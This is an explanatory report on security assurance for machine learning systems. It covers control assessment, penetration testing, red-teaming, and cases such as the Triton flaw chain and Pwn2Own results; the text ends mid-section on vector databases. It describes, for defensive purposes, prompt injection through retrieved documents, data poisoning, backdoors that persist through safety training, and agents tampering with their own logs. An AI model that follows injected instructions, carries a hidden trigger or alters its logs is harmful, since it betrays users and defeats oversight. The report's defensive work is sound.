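# Security assurance for machine learning systems: formal assessment, penetration testing, red-teaming, secret scanning and redaction

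## What is tested in a machine learning system, and what each method asks

Security assurance is evidence, gathered by stated methods, that a system meets stated security goals. Most of the methods are older than modern AI. Auditors compare a system's safeguards with a list of requirements, and hired testers try to break in and report how they did it. Machine learning systems need both, since a model runs on ordinary servers behind ordinary logins. They also need tests of the model itself, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

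A machine learning system consists of a trained model and the data, code, servers, credentials, tools and logs it runs with. Some models are predictive, such as a fraud detector that sorts payments into legitimate and suspect. Others are generative, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over many steps.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI. Testers have tended to examine either the AI components or the conventional ones, but not both. In the literature review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, none of the 69 papers on conventional red teams (groups that imitate attackers) described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning for conventional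 weaknesses or exploiting them.

### The parts, and what an attacker wants from each

Attackers may try to steal training data, which can include medical records or private messages, or to alter it, since someone who controls some of the examples has some control over what the model learns. Publishers of web-scale datasets often supply a list of links instead of the data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains behind those links and replace their content with malicious content. The basic defence is for the publisher to post a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) of each file, and for the downloader to check that the file received matches it.

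The model file holds the weights, the numbers that training produced. A competitor with a stolen copy avoids the cost of training. An attacker with the weights (white-box access) can search for weaknesses offline, while one with black-box access can only send queries and observe the answers. Developers also commonly build on models from third parties, and a malicious supplier can train in a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after fine-tuning or further safety training.

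The inference server loads the model file and answers requests. An intruder on the server can use its expensive processors, read every question and answer, and possibly move on to other machines. Attackers who only want to stop the server can use energy-latency attacks, which are inputs that make a model do far more computation than normal.

The application is the code around the server that users interact with. It adds the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), checks who the user is and passes on the model's output. If it inserts that output directly into a web page or a database command, anyone who can steer the model can attack the page or the database too.

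Many applications also fetch documents and add them to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). An attacker may want to read other people's documents or plant one. *AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), tells testers to bypass the model and query the document index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, the test fails even if the model leaves it out of its answer, because the data has already got past the access controls. The guide also tells testers to try to reconstruct the original text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each passage in the index.

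Tools let the model send email, run code or look up orders, and an attacker who manipulates the model can use the tools' permissions. A secret is a string that grants access, such as a password, API key, token or private key, and anyone who has one can often bypass the model.

Logs are easy to forget, but they record prompts, answers and tool calls, so they collect personal data and any passwords that users paste into the chat. An intruder may want to read them, or edit them to hide the intrusion. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, includes personally identifiable information in the audit information that an organisation must protect from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. For agents, OWASP adds a check that the agent cannot suppress or alter its own logs under attack.

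### The main attacks

In evasion, the attacker changes an input, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a deployed model produces a wrong output. Researchers have caused vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, either in general or only on inputs the attacker chooses.

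An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by rebuilding it from its answers to queries. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes how a tester would attempt the second method. The tester finds an interface with no rate limit, sends a high volume of queries by script, and uses the answers to reconstruct a working replica. Extracting training data also requires only queries. Generative models memorise portions of their training data, and the attacker looks for prompts that make the model reproduce them.

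Prompt injection is the act of placing text in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or tool result, and the victim is then usually the person using the system. The attack works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name.

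A model file can execute code regardless of how the model behaves. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, store instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include arbitrary commands that run when the file is loaded. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues mentions malicious code from suppliers but leaves attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, so a team that worked from it alone could test for everything else and still load a malicious file.

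An attacker needs control of an input for evasion, of training examples for poisoning, and of something the model will read for indirect injection. To decide what to test, a tester needs to know which of these an attacker could plausibly control.

### Claims, threat models and clean results

A threat model specifies who may attack, with what access and means, and to what end. NIST defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim about security or privacy, and adds that assurance usually relates to specific claims and rests on credible evidence. Testers can test the claim that "a stranger with only chat access cannot obtain another customer's order history", whereas "the system is secure" is too vague for any method to support.

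Another glossary entry, NIST's *System Assurance*, sets a stricter standard by requiring justified confidence that the system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Testing alone cannot meet that standard, because a test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a test that finds something. One working attack refutes the claim about order histories, but a week of failed attacks supports it only to the extent that those attacks would have worked on a vulnerable system.

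A confirmed exploit is stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose testers initially give a flaw a 50% chance of being present, and their test would catch it 60% of the time if it were. A confirmed exploit raises the probability of the flaw to 100%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 29% (0.5 × 0.4, divided by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5). In practice, few testers know their test's detection rate. They can make a clean result more informative by giving themselves more access than a real attacker would have, which is the main reason to run white-box tests.

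There is also a theoretical limit for language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. They still think testing before release is worthwhile. It can't guarantee that a model has no vulnerabilities, but it can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack require more resources than most attackers will commit.

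### The four methods, and redaction

In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) divide an assessor's work into testing, examining and interviewing, and warn that no single technique gives a complete picture. Four methods matter most for securing machine learning systems.

A formal security assessment checks whether each required control exists and works within a defined system boundary. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Under NIST's procedures, assessors verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. According to the announcement of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), such assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork for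 auditors.

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to exploit weaknesses within an agreed scope and show the consequences. A vulnerability scanner reports only that a weakness may exist, whereas a penetration tester confirms it by exploiting it. Scarfone and colleagues write that most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. They say that testing once a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between, because the work is expensive and can damage live systems. When the target is a model, success may be a matter of degree. Harguess and Ward give the example of a hostile input that cuts a classifier's accuracy by 10%. Whether this matters depends on what the classifier is for.

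In red-teaming, testers pursue an adversary's goal by any route the rules allow. For AI models, the word usually means a structured search for harmful or insecure behaviour, and practitioners disagree about how far the two activities should be grouped together. Continuous red-teaming repeats the exercise automatically or on a schedule as models, prompts, tools and attacks change.

Secret scanning automatically searches code, data, logs and files for exposed secrets. The urgent finds are live secrets, which the provider still accepts.

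Redaction means removing or replacing personal data in text, images or logs. It is a control that testers have to check, and it produces no evidence about security by itself. Testers also have to redact their own transcripts and screenshots, which can accumulate other people's names and addresses.

| Method | Question asked | Object examined | When it runs | What counts as a finding | What a clean result means |
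|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal security assessment | Do the required safeguards exist and work? | Controls inside a defined boundary | Before approval, then on a schedule and after major changes | A missing or ineffective control | The assessed controls work; attacks that no control addresses remain open |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker get in, and what follows? | The servers, software or model interfaces in scope | For days or weeks, often yearly or before a launch | A working exploit with a demonstrated consequence | These testers found no way in, within this scope and time |
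| Continuous red-teaming | Can an adversary still reach a given goal? | The model and application as they currently run | On a schedule, or at each change of model, prompt or tool | A successful attack, with its success rate | The current attack set fails at the measured rate; new attacks may not |
| Secret scanning | Has anyone left a usable credential exposed? | Code and its history, datasets, logs, model repositories | At each code change, plus periodic sweeps | An exposed secret, most urgently a live one | No string matched the scanner's rules in the places it searched |
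| Redaction check | Does personal data survive the filter? | Text, images and logs after redaction | Before storage, sharing or training, and on samples later | A name, number or other identifier still present | The filter missed nothing in the sample that the checkers could recognise |

### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

An LLM may give different answers to the same question, because the software normally picks each next word at random from a set of weighted options. An attack that fails on one run can work on the next, so OWASP tells testers to run each test several times and report rates instead of a single pass or fail. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under stated conditions.

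Testing can easily miss attacks that rarely succeed. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1% of the time, 100 tries will all fail about 37% of the time. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. An attacker who automates 5,000 tries has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once with an attack that works once in a thousand tries. Real attackers also adapt between tries, which the formula ignores. OWASP warns that a model's resistance to a single hostile message does not predict how it will respond after ten turns of gradual pressure.

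Machine learning systems also lack a complete specification to test against. A tester can check that a login page refuses a wrong password, but nobody can write down the right response to every sentence a person might type, so someone has to judge the output. Simple pattern matching will spot a leaked phone number, but OWASP notes that other harmful answers need a human or another model to recognise them. Engineers cannot yet audit a model's weights the way they audit source code, so reading the model's internals does not solve the problem. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software, could in principle give guarantees, but Vassilev and colleagues say that they need more research to scale to large models at an acceptable cost. Flaws are also harder to repair than in ordinary software, where a small code change fixes many bugs. Sinha and colleagues observe that researchers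 have studied images designed to fool models for over a decade with little progress on robustness.

A system's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. The developer may retrain the model or reword the system prompt. Someone may also quantize the model, which means reducing the precision of its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model looked benign at full precision but became harmful once quantized, so a test of the original file would have missed the problem.

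Conventional change control can overlook an edit to a company wiki, yet if the wiki feeds the document index, the edit can carry a prompt injection. In its catalogue, NIST describes system changes as modifications to hardware, software, firmware and configuration settings, and asks organisations to verify the affected controls afterwards. A wiki edit doesn't fit that description well. OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live system, and rerunning the tests regularly. It also has testers delete a source document and then check that the index and its caches no longer return it.

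## Formal security assessment against a set of controls

NIST's SP 800-53A is the standard manual for formal security assessment and the companion to SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls. NIST published the current edition in January 2022 and updated it in November 2023 (NIST, 2022). *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the manual's procedures for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government data. It is shorter and shows the structure of the procedures well.

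NIST considers both the functionality of the controls in its catalogue, meaning how strong the safeguard is, and the assurance that they work. An assessment adds only to the assurance. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the withdrawn 2014 edition of its assessment manual, calls assessment "an information-gathering activity, not a security- or privacy-producing activity". It advises organisations to balance spending on safeguards against spending on checking them.

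### From the boundary to the decision

The assessor and the owner first draw the system boundary, which determines whose machines, accounts, data and staff the assessor will examine. It is easy to draw this boundary too narrowly for a machine learning system. Copies of the weights may be in a training cluster, a model registry, several inference servers, a backup and a researcher's notebook, and an assessor who examines only the inference servers would miss the others. In an outline of new guidance for predictive models, NIST (2026) includes machine learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings in the configuration that an organisation should record.

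Some safeguards come from outside the system's boundary. For example, a company may run one login service for all its systems, and a cloud provider guards its own buildings. If someone has already assessed these shared controls, assessors can reuse the results.

Next, the organisation chooses its controls. NIST publishes baselines, which are starter sets of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage, and the organisation adjusts them to fit. Many controls contain blanks to fill in, such as how long an account may sit idle before an administrator disables it. Under Ross and Pillitteri's procedures, the assessor first checks that the organisation has defined the value. A lax value can pass this check, so anyone reading the results needs to see the values the organisation chose.

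The assessor then collects evidence in three ways. They examine material such as policies, settings files and logs, and interview the people responsible for the safeguard. They also test the safeguard by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. Assessors can test human activities as well as software, for instance by having staff restore a backup or rehearse their response to an incident.

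Each control breaks down into determination statements, short claims that the assessor can confirm or not. The assessor marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and Ross and Pillitteri note that the second label also applies when the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system. In a penetration test it usually counts in the system's favor, because an attack that nobody had time to try leaves no finding in the report.

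Every shortfall goes on a list with an owner, a planned fix and a date, and the assessor later checks that the fixes worked. A senior official decides whether the system may run with the remaining risk. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. But developers must tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. ETSI also warns that AI systems will carry higher risk even with controls in place.

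### How closely, and how many

Two assessors can follow the same procedure and do very different amounts of work. NIST describes the difference in terms of depth (how closely the assessor looks) and coverage (how much the assessor looks at). Each has three levels: basic, focused and comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for earlier editions of the manual, uses a different verb for each level of depth. An assessor "reviews" a document for required content and obvious errors, "studies" it for stronger evidence, or "analyses" it for good grounds to believe that it is correct, complete and consistent. For a safeguard in operation, the verbs are "observe", "inspect" and "analyse". Basic coverage uses a representative sample, focused coverage adds important items to it, and comprehensive coverage uses a "sufficiently large" sample.

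An assessment that checks only a small sample can easily miss problems. Suppose 40 service accounts can reach a company's model store, and 2 of them have more access than they need. An assessor who checks 5 accounts at random will miss both with probability (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%. Checking 20 accounts reduces that to 24%. A script could compare all 40 with the approved list in seconds, so there is little reason to sample access rights. Sampling is easier to justify for interviews, because each one takes an hour of somebody's day.

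Assessing some controls requires results from others, so NIST suggests identifying which controls to assess first. For example, an assessor needs an inventory of model copies before checking who can open them.

### One control worked through: who can read the weights

Control AC-6 (least privilege), as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In its outline for predictive models, NIST applies the control to models, pipelines and AI agents as well. It suggests giving every training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

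Imagine a hospital group that has fine-tuned a model on patient records. An assessor could adapt Ross and Pillitteri's procedure for privileged accounts into four statements:

1. The group has named the people and services that may read the weights.
2. Nobody and nothing else can read them.
3. Each service has its own account, which opens only what that service needs.
4. Administrators use ordinary accounts for ordinary work.

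The assessor reads the access policy, then exports the permissions from every place that holds a copy of the weights and compares them with the policy. The assessor also interviews the engineers who grant access about anything the policy leaves vague, such as how people get emergency access and what happens to that access when they change jobs. To test the controls, the assessor signs in with a data labeller's account and tries to download the weights, then signs in as the inference service and tries to open the patient records. The assessor also revokes a test account's access and tries to use the account again, since an old login token may still work. The system should block and log every attempt.

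Suppose all of this goes well, except that the training pipeline and the inference server share one account. That account can read every version of the model and the records used to train it, so an intruder on the public-facing server could copy them all. The assessor marks statement 3 "other than satisfied". The group then creates two accounts with narrower permissions and revokes the old credential, and the assessor repeats the test.

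Fully passing AC-6 would not rule out theft by query, in which the attacker never opens the file. NIST covers this under a separate control, SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration. It suggests testing whether an attacker can give the model partial information and get more of the training data back. SC-7(10) is not in the moderate baseline, so a hospital that relied on that baseline alone could restrict access to the file without ever testing whether the model's answers leak data.

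### What AI control sets add

An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of the catalogue for one kind of system. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists planned overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The newest document on the page is the January 2026 outline for predictive models. NIST had intended to release a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, but the page listed none when it was updated in October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

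The outline covers eleven sample controls, five from the moderate baseline and six from outside it. NIST doesn't reword any of them, and it fills in an open parameter in only one, calling for vulnerability scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or pipeline. The rest is guidance on how to interpret the existing controls.

Some of that guidance is useful. NIST notes that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and widens the required impact analysis to cover libraries and the data pipeline. This helps catch changes that conventional change control overlooks. Other parts will not carry over easily to language models. NIST wants systems to parse incoming data for hidden system commands, which is reasonable for sensor readings, but a parser cannot reliably distinguish an injected prompt from the ordinary text that a chatbot receives.

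NIST ties each control to numbered attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December, so the agent overlays will probably need a new mapping. NIST also invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them, so a supplier that claims to "use the NIST overlays" should be able to say which controls it means.

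*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) works at a higher level, applying the general security outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Only one of its three focus areas is the security of AI systems; the others are using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025. The project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, held working sessions in April and May 2026, and NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft.

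Europe is further along. ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards. It has 13 principles, covering design to disposal, and many of its provisions are specific to machine learning. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, and rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. If they offer an API to outsiders, they must apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits on queries.

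In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Operators "shall" log what users and the system do, but only "should" analyse the logs. Developers "shall" test a system before release, but only "should" use independent testers. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement without analysing its logs or using independent testers.

On weights, ETSI requires "proportionate protections" where they could be confidential. An assessor can't judge what is proportionate without knowing who might want to steal them. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues addressed this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, which describes 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

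| Level | Attacker that the safeguards should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The requirements for passing depend on the security level. At SL2, the hospital's assessor could focus on whether outsiders can reach the weights. At SL3, the assessor would also have to check whether one dishonest administrator could steal them. Compliance with AC-6 alone is not enough to establish this, because the administrator's access is legitimate.

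### Who can certify what

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that organisations can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A certificate covers an organisation's processes and does not show that any particular model resists attack. It applies only within a stated scope, so a buyer should check that the scope includes the product on offer.

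| Control set | Stage | Who can certify against it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 and its AI overlays | Catalogue in use; overlays in outline | NIST issues no certificate. Outside or in-house assessors report, and a senior official accepts the risk |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted standard | The standard appoints no certifier. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance |
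| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard | Accredited certification bodies, for the management system |
| RAND security levels | Published research | Nobody; organisations use them as a benchmark |

Assessors vary in how independent they are of the systems they assess. Ross and Pillitteri allow developers, system owners, internal security staff or outside auditors to carry out an assessment. They also point out that independent laboratories can afford to test a commercial product in greater depth when customers will install it in hundreds of thousands of systems. The same reasoning applies to widely shared machine learning software, because one good audit can serve all its users.

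### An audit of one component: safetensors

In 2023 Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models, commissioned such an audit with EleutherAI and Stability AI. The security firm Trail of Bits audited safetensors, a file format meant to replace pickle. A safetensors file contains a header that describes the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. Unlike a pickle file, it has no place for commands.

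The auditors reviewed the format and the library that reads it. Hugging Face reported in May 2023 that the auditors had found no critical flaw that would let a file run an attacker's code. They did find imprecise parts of the specification and missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. One program might read such a file as harmless weights while another reads it as something else. The developers tightened the specification, added the checks and expanded the library's tests.

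The result is narrow but valuable, because it supports a claim about one piece of software on which many systems rely. It doesn't extend to the models stored in the format, and a model with a backdoor in its weights still loads normally from a safetensors file.

### Can a system pass every control and still be broken?

Assessors often take controls one at a time. The Art of Service's *Assess Security and Privacy Capabilities*, a commercial summary of part of SP 800-53A, describes a step intended to correct this, in which the assessor judges whether a set of controls together delivers the intended capability. For a hospital, that capability might be preventing outsiders from obtaining its machine learning model, which would depend on access rights, exfiltration limits and supplier contracts.

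That step helps with gaps between known controls, but not with buggy safeguards or attacks that no control addresses. The safetensors library, for example, already had some input checks, so an assessor could easily have marked "input validation" as satisfied. People noticed the missing checks only by reading the code.

Defenders of formal assessment reply that only this method examines ownership, process and recovery. Data poisoning supports their case. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and recommends recording the source of public training data and the date and time of collection. A developer who learns that a website served malicious files in March can use those records to work out which models were trained on them and go back to an earlier one, instead of having to guess or retrain. A penetration tester would have little reason to notice that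 the records were missing, since no exploit depends on them.

Supervisors concerned with whole organisations assess much more than security. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. Cybersecurity and testing are two of its sixteen components. Others cover accountability, suppliers, operational resilience and internal audit.

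The word "only" is too strong, though. A simulated intrusion also shows whether anyone notices and how quickly they respond, often more convincingly than a written procedure does. Formal assessment has an advantage on recovery only if the assessor goes beyond the paperwork. Reading the recovery plan and interviewing its author shows only that a plan exists. To test whether recovery works, the assessor could pick a past date, have the team restore the model, system prompt and document index as they stood that day, and compare the hashes with the record. ETSI requires organisations to test their recovery plans, but only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state.

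Formal assessment can also use the other methods. Penetration testing is control CA-8 in NIST's catalogue, and NIST proposes to include it in the overlay for predictive models. An assessor can confirm that a test took place, that its scope matched the system boundary and that someone fixed what the testers found. Judging whether the testers looked in the right places is harder and requires some knowledge of how they work.

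## Penetration testing of the software and infrastructure around a model

Most of the software around a model consists of ordinary servers, databases and development tools, so penetration testers attack it much as they would any other company system. Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting phases.

During planning, before anyone touches the system, the testers and the owner set goals, get management's written approval and agree on rules of engagement. The rules cover which machines, methods and hours are allowed, whom to call if something breaks, and what will happen to the data the testers collect. If the owner supplies internet addresses, the testers should check that the owner controls them, because otherwise they may break into someone else's server.

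For a machine learning system, the owner also has to decide whether the testers may copy the weights or open training records. It is safer to place a dummy file next to the weights and let the testers prove their access by reading that file. Harguess and Ward note that testers usually work on a staging copy to avoid corrupting the live model or exposing users' data. The results apply to the live system only if the copy has the same software versions, accounts and network connections.

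In the discovery phase, testers gather public information about the target, scan for machines and identify the software each one runs. They compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. Checking by hand is much slower than running a scanner, but it can find new or obscure flaws.

In the attack phase, testers try to exploit what they found during discovery. The first success usually gives them a low-level account or a view of another part of the network rather than full control, so they return to discovery with their new access and repeat the process. The rules of the test can require them to stop when the next step would cause damage.

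Suppose the hospital group in the earlier example had hired testers before it split its shared account. On the internal network, they find a notebook server with no login. Staff thought this was harmless because outsiders can't reach the server. But the notebook runs under the account that the training pipeline and the inference server share, so the testers can read every version of the model and the patient records behind it. They open the dummy file, stop and phone their contact. A scanner might have flagged the missing login, but it would not have shown that the notebook gave access to the model and patient records.

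Reporting takes place throughout the other phases. Testers log each command with its time and target so that the owner can tell their activity from a real intruder's, and they report critical flaws immediately. The final report should cover root causes as well as individual flaws. If five servers lack the same update, for example, the update process needs fixing too. Because the report could help an attacker break in, Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting it and keeping it away from everyday systems. After the owner makes repairs, the testers need to repeat the original test exactly to confirm that the repairs worked.

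### What the testers know at the start

In a black-box test, the testers have no inside knowledge and get little more than an address. In a grey-box test, they have partial knowledge, which might include an ordinary user's account and some documentation. In a white-box test, they have full knowledge, including source code, network diagrams and perhaps an administrator's account. Scarfone and colleagues recommend running outsider tests before insider tests, particularly if the same people do both, so that the testers don't use information an outsider would lack.

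A black-box test most realistically shows what a stranger could do in the time available. But the client pays for days of searching that a patient attacker could do for free, so a white-box test usually finds more flaws for the same money. A grey-box test often suits machine learning systems best, because many plausible attackers already have some access. For instance, a contractor may have a notebook account, and a cloud customer may rent part of a GPU server.

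A separate choice is whether to tell the owner's technical staff about the test. A covert test shows how the staff respond to an intrusion, but the testers must work slowly to avoid notice, and they find fewer flaws.

### Scanning versus testing: the Triton case

A vulnerability scanner mostly matches the software it finds against a list of known flaws. It is quick and cheap, but it raises many false alarms and can't detect unpublished flaws. It also rates each flaw separately. Scarfone and colleagues warn that several low-risk flaws can be dangerous in combination, so relying on the scanner leaves a team "falsely confident".

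*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, a post by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws that an attacker could chain together in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a popular open-source program for running models. An error message revealed the name of a private area of the server's memory. A separate feature let users share memory with the server but did not check whether the memory they named was their own. An attacker with no login could give this feature the leaked name, read and alter the server's internal data, and from there potentially take over the machine.

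A successful attacker could steal the models, read users' requests, change the answers or move on to other machines. The flaws were in the component that runs Python models. Several other parts of Triton also use this component, so a company with no Python models could still be vulnerable.

Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed all three flaws 81 days later, on 4 August, in version 25.07. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists all earlier versions as affected. During those 81 days, scanners had no published entry to match. Even afterwards, a scanner that rated each flaw separately would have understated the severity of at least one, which BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* scores at 5.9 out of 10.

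The fix is to update both Triton and its Python component. Owners can also limit the damage from similar future flaws by requiring a login to reach the server, running it under an account with few permissions and restricting which other machines it can contact.

### Pwn2Own: AI infrastructure under attack on stage

In the Pwn2Own contest, researchers win money by breaking into named products within a time limit. Its organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, added an AI category in 2025. Contestants had to run their own code on the target, according to Trend Micro's *Pwn2Own Berlin Zero Days nicht nur für KI*, so prompt injection alone was not enough. Vendors receive details of the flaws privately. After the 2026 contest, they had 90 days to release fixes before publication, according to Paganini (2026) in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day Three*.

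The daily results come from *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). The table counts attempts on AI infrastructure, excluding withdrawn entries and attacks on coding assistants. "Known" means someone had already reported the flaw.

| Software | What it does | Attempts that worked, 2025 | Attempts that worked, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | Runs models on a server | 5 of 7 (4 used known flaws) | None made |
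| Ollama | Runs models on the user's own machine | None made | 1 of 1 (partly known) |
| LM Studio | Runs models on the user's own machine | None made | 2 of 2 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to many different models | None made | 3 of 3 (1 known, 1 partly known) |
| Chroma | Stores embeddings for document search | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Redis | Database with vector search | 1 of 1 | None made |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Database with AI features | None made | 0 of 1 |
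| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives isolated programs access to GPUs | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models between formats | None made | 4 of 4 (1 known) |

Of 25 attempts, 21 worked. An ordinary penetration tester is unlikely to succeed as often, because the contestants chose their targets and arrived with exploits they had already built. Still, the results show that skilled people could find serious flaws in widely used AI software. Many of the winning attacks chained several flaws together. In 2025 the only full win against Triton took four, Childs reported, and in 2026 a team used five to break LM Studio.

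Four of the five successful attacks on Triton used flaws that NVIDIA knew about but had not yet patched, so installing every update would not have stopped them. Until patches were available, an owner's only protection was to limit who could reach the server.

Failed attempts at the contest are weaker evidence of security than they seem. On 15 May 2025, Wiz's team ran out of time on stage while attacking Triton, and that same day Wiz reported its chain of Triton flaws to NVIDIA. Wiz doesn't say whether this was the exploit it had brought to the contest, but Triton was certainly vulnerable when it survived the session. Oracle's database also withstood an attack in 2026, but only one contestant tried, which is thin evidence that it is secure. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), contestants left three of that year's thirteen AI targets untested.

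### Model files, notebooks and registries

Commands hidden in a pickle file run with the permissions of whoever loads it. On a training cluster, those permissions may include access to the data and to other models. A tester can demonstrate the problem with a harmless file that leaves a marker on any machine that loads it.

The best fix is to use safetensors files instead of pickle. NVIDIA's red team suggests a compromise in an undated introduction to its work. Researchers may keep using pickle during development, but the organisation blocks it elsewhere and converts production models to ONNX, a format less prone to running code. This protects the live service but leaves researchers' machines exposed, and those often hold valuable data and credentials.

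Software that converts models between formats also needs protection. In 2026, four teams attacked Megatron Bridge, which converts models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's, and all four succeeded. One team exploited an overly permissive allowlist, and another used file paths that led outside the intended folder. It is safer to convert untrusted models on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

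Jupyter notebooks let researchers write and run code in a browser. NVIDIA's red team says in a post that people often start Jupyter servers with the login switched off. Anyone who can reach such a server can run code as the researcher. Experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of training runs, have had similar problems. When the post appeared, TensorBoard had no login and MLflow had none by default, and an attacker who reached an MLflow server could take over its host by sending it malicious data to load.

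The fix for both kinds of tool is to require a login where one exists and to block access from other networks. The red team accepts that TensorBoard has no login, but wants someone to know this and set the network rules accordingly.

A model registry stores approved versions of models and supplies them to the servers that run them. The usual fault is that too many people or programs can change its contents. An attacker who replaces a model there doesn't need to break into the inference server, because the normal release process will install the replacement. NVIDIA's red team practices with one scenario in which outsiders have altered production models in a public storage folder.

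To fix this, the owner should restrict who can write to the registry and have each server verify a model's digital signature before loading it. A plain hash also works if the owner keeps it outside the registry. Otherwise, the attacker can replace both the model and the hash.

### Vector databases and shared GPU hosts

A vector database holds the embeddings that an application searches to find relevant documents. Its simplest security fault is a missing password. Trend Micro reports that many Chroma databases are reachable from the internet and that many of these need no credentials, so an attacker could read possibly sensitive material without exploiting a software bug.

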